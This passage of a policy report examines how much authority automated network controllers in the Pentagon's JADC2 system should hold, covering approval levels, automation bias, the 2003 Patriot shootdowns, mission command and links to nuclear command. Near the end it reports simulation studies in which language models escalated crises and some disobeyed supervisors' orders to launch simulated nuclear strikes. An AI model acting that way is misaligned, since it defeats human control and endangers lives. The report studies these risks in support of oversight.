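DOD does not always follow its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials on ten military AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with DOD's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. In February, only three of the ten authorised posts were filled in the office that helps teach those principles. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But a network controller without monitoring would not meet the White House's definition of controllability.

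### Why the network is a command matter

In most headquarters, signal staff manage the network while the commander directs the battle. Automation makes that division harder to keep, because when the network runs short of capacity, the software controlling it determines which reports the commander sees and which units receive orders.

Suppose the Army radar in the port example first labels the approaching object as a missile, then corrects the label to an airliner a few seconds later. The correction is one 200-byte track update among thousands. If jamming has cut capacity and the controller classes track updates as routine, it may delay this one behind other traffic. The admiral follows the rules and approves a shot at the airliner based on the best information on the screen. The decision formally meets the directive's requirement for human judgement, but software that the directive does not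 cover caused the mistake.

A network controller can also redistribute authority through the way it allocates capacity. If it gives one brigade enough capacity for video and another only enough for text, headquarters will probably supervise the first more closely and leave the second to act by itself. A commander might want this arrangement, but the decision should be the commander's.

DOD is already giving software some authority over the radio spectrum. Its Project Spectrum Strike is "AI-driven software to coordinate, authorize, and deconflict" government use of frequencies, according to the DOD release *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The release is about counter-drone equipment and does not explain which authorisations would still need a person.

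### Four levels of authority

The software can have more or less freedom to act, and a lost link affects each level differently:

| Level | What the software does | If it cannot reach the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends a change, which a person then makes | Nothing changes |
| Act on approval | Prepares a change and makes it once a person agrees | Nothing changes |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces a change and makes it after a set delay | The change goes ahead |
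| Act and report | Makes the change immediately and logs it | The change goes ahead and the report waits |

While the network is connected, a supervisor can stop a change whether the software needs approval first or proceeds unless vetoed. If jamming cuts the supervisor off, software that needs approval will not make the change, but software subject only to a veto will. A designer who chooses the veto has in effect decided to let the software act alone in the worst conditions.

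DOD has published no rule that assigns network actions to these levels. The assignments below are this report's own analysis, based on how fast the action has to happen, whether anyone can undo it, and how it affects what the commander can see and whom the commander can reach.

| Action | Time available | Can it be undone? | Effect on command | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change channel | A second or less | Yes, if both ends have a fallback channel | Usually none | Act and report |
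| Reroute traffic | Seconds | Yes, but a new transmission may already have revealed a position | Some delay, or a unit exposed | Act and report on routes the commander has allowed |
| Shed traffic | Seconds to a minute | The capacity can be restored, but a late warning is useless | The commander loses information, perhaps without noticing | Act unless vetoed, within limits set beforehand |
| Isolate a node | Usually minutes | The link can be restored, but not what the unit did alone | The commander cannot reach the unit | Act on approval |
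| Change the priorities | Minutes to hours | Mostly | Changes whose messages matter | Advise |

Requiring human approval for channel changes would be unworkable. If 40 radios each need a new channel every 30 seconds, operators must make 80 decisions a minute. At five seconds per decision, this would occupy seven people full-time, and each radio would stay jammed until its change was approved. This is the strongest argument for General McFarlane's view that manual switching cannot keep up. The argument does not apply to isolating a unit, a decision that might come up twice an hour and leaves an officer time to call the unit on another radio.

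Shedding traffic is the hardest case, because it can be as urgent as rerouting and do as much harm as isolation. Ten seconds gives an officer time to stop the software from cutting off a whole company, but not to read what the company was sending. The commander should therefore set limits in advance. For example, the controller could cut video and slow position reports on its own, but need approval before it delays a fire mission or takes any unit below a minimum data rate.

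The requirement for human approval before isolating a device also needs an exception. If a captured tablet is sending false fire missions, waiting five minutes for approval could get people killed. The software could immediately block the tablet's fire missions and report it, but leave the rest of its connection in place until a person decides whether to isolate it. A false alarm would then do less harm, though it would still be serious for a unit that needs artillery.

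Approval also depends on being able to reach an authorised officer. If a battalion's network splits and the only authorised officer is on the other side of the split, a compromised radio stays connected indefinitely. Planners can name a second officer in each company who takes over after, say, two minutes without contact.

### How well people catch mistakes

Human approval helps only if the person notices bad proposals. Suppose a controller proposes 200 changes, of which ten are harmful. An officer catches half of the harmful ones but also blocks 5% of the 190 good ones. The review therefore prevents five harmful changes and blocks nine or ten good ones. It is worthwhile if a harmful change does more than about twice as much damage as blocking a good one. That is probably true for isolating a unit but not for changing a channel.

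Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the share of errors that the officer catches. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive at DOD, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. Participants gave an answer, and those in the treatment groups then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers.

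People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect of knowledge levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and describing the adviser as highly competent also made a difference.

The participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't predict how often a signal officer would approve a bad route. But it suggests that a short introductory course could make officers trust the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Vendors' claims about accuracy could do the same.

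*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested people on a more rushed task. Participants saw a quick series of images, some marked as enemies and some as civilians, then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. They could not check the image again, just as an officer who sees only the controller's summary of a link cannot check the data behind it.

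### The Patriot shootings

Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These incidents are better evidence about trained crews than either experiment, but two are too few to tell us much about how often people fail.

On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on false alarms.

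The crew also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not have the full picture of the airspace. A person was in the loop and decided to fire, but the crew had no source of information that could have contradicted the computer. Better links might have supplied one.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew's superiors ordered the launchers made ready. The order was only meant to prepare for a decision to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Network software can lead to the same mistake. An officer who marks a link "available for backup" may not realise that the controller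 will immediately move a brigade's traffic onto it.

In its 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises DOD, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. This approach made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost half the time.

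The cases support the argument that when people must act quickly without understanding what a system is doing, they are left responsible for decisions they do not control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. DOD's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, keep personnel responsible for the use of AI. That is the right rule for accountability, but it does not give an officer the time or the additional sensor needed to find a mistake.

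The objection doesn't justify slowing every decision. A Patriot crew that waited five minutes would have lost the base to a real missile. It is better to give people fewer decisions with more information about each. For network changes, the officer could see the raw measurements from both ends of a link beside the controller's recommendation. Exercises could also include deliberately bad proposals. If an officer catches 14 of 20, commanders at least have a rough estimate of how often the approval step stops a bad change.

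### Subordinates who act on intent

Mission command offers a different answer, which is to need fewer messages in the first place, because subordinates already know what the commander wants.

JADC2 could weaken this practice. In *Mission (Command) Complete*, McGiffin (2024), an Army captain writing in a military journal, argues that commanders traditionally delegated because they were too far from the fighting to decide in time. AI and a connected battlefield would give them accurate information almost immediately, making much of the hierarchy between senior commanders and the front "extraneous and cumbersome". He concludes that the military has to modify mission command to get the full benefit of JADC2.

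The argument is reasonable when the links work. A commander who can see both an Army radar and a Navy destroyer may well choose better than either unit's officer. But McGiffin also points out that an enemy can exploit every step between the sensor and the weapon, including communications. Moving decisions up the hierarchy requires more communication, which is the easiest step to jam.

Suppose a company faces 12 significant decisions an hour and its link to headquarters is down 60% of the time. If it needs approval for all 12, on average about seven will have to wait. If its orders already cover ten of them, only two need approval, and about one will have to wait. The commander gives up some control over the other ten, and the company will sometimes choose worse than headquarters would have. Subordinates' competence and the commander's trust in them make this easier to accept, and McGiffin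 lists both competence and trust among the seven principles of mission command.

The opposing regiment at Fort Irwin already works this way with its radios, since its junior commanders choose when to switch links. Its success against visiting brigades suggests that practice and delegation can replace some central automation, but is weaker evidence that they can replace automation altogether. A company cannot learn from its commander's intent which frequency is clear, or that a nearby company has just chosen the same one.

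The two approaches are compatible if the software's authority matches the officer's. A battalion's controller would manage shared links while it could reach everyone. If the network split, each company's software would manage local channels under the company commander, within a reserved set of frequencies. The commander's intent would also have to cover the network, for example by ranking fire missions above video and stating when a company may stop transmitting. An officer can write these instructions in a few lines before the mission, and they would still apply when nobody can ask for clarification.

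### The link to nuclear command

JADC2's planners also want to connect it to the systems through which the president would receive warning of a nuclear attack and order a response. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that the fourth of the five lines of effort in DOD's 2022 strategy is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with JADC2. Integration could mean anything from common data standards to shared radios, and it does not by itself mean that AI would take part in a launch decision.

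US policy has been stricter for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include the network, because a controller that drops a warning message, or delays the report that a warning was false, affects what the president knows even though it has no role in launching weapons.

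Nuclear warning traffic is also poorly suited to automated allocation. It is rare, so a controller that learns from past demand would predict almost none, and it is far too important to balance against other traffic using priority weights. A reserved channel that the controller cannot reallocate avoids both problems but leaves its capacity idle nearly all the time.

Sharing links creates another danger even if the software works perfectly. James Acton (2018), in *Escalation through Entanglement*, argued that attacks on systems with both nuclear and conventional uses could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. An enemy that jams a satellite to stop artillery orders might also unintentionally cut off nuclear warning. An automatic controller could add to the confusion by isolating a ground station it has wrongly flagged as compromised. Officers who saw several links disappear at once would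 then have to work out whether the cause was an attack or their own software.

Fujimoto and Benz are more concerned about AI that gives advice. They cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A 2025 study of 12 newer models, by Xu and colleagues, found that some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

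These were games with general-purpose models, so their results do not show how a military system would behave, and they have little bearing on software that chooses routes. They are a good reason to keep course-of-action tools away from nuclear decisions. However, if conventional and nuclear command systems share a data layer, an AI-generated assessment from a conventional headquarters could reach a nuclear one without a label identifying its source, and officers there would check it without knowing that a machine had produced it.
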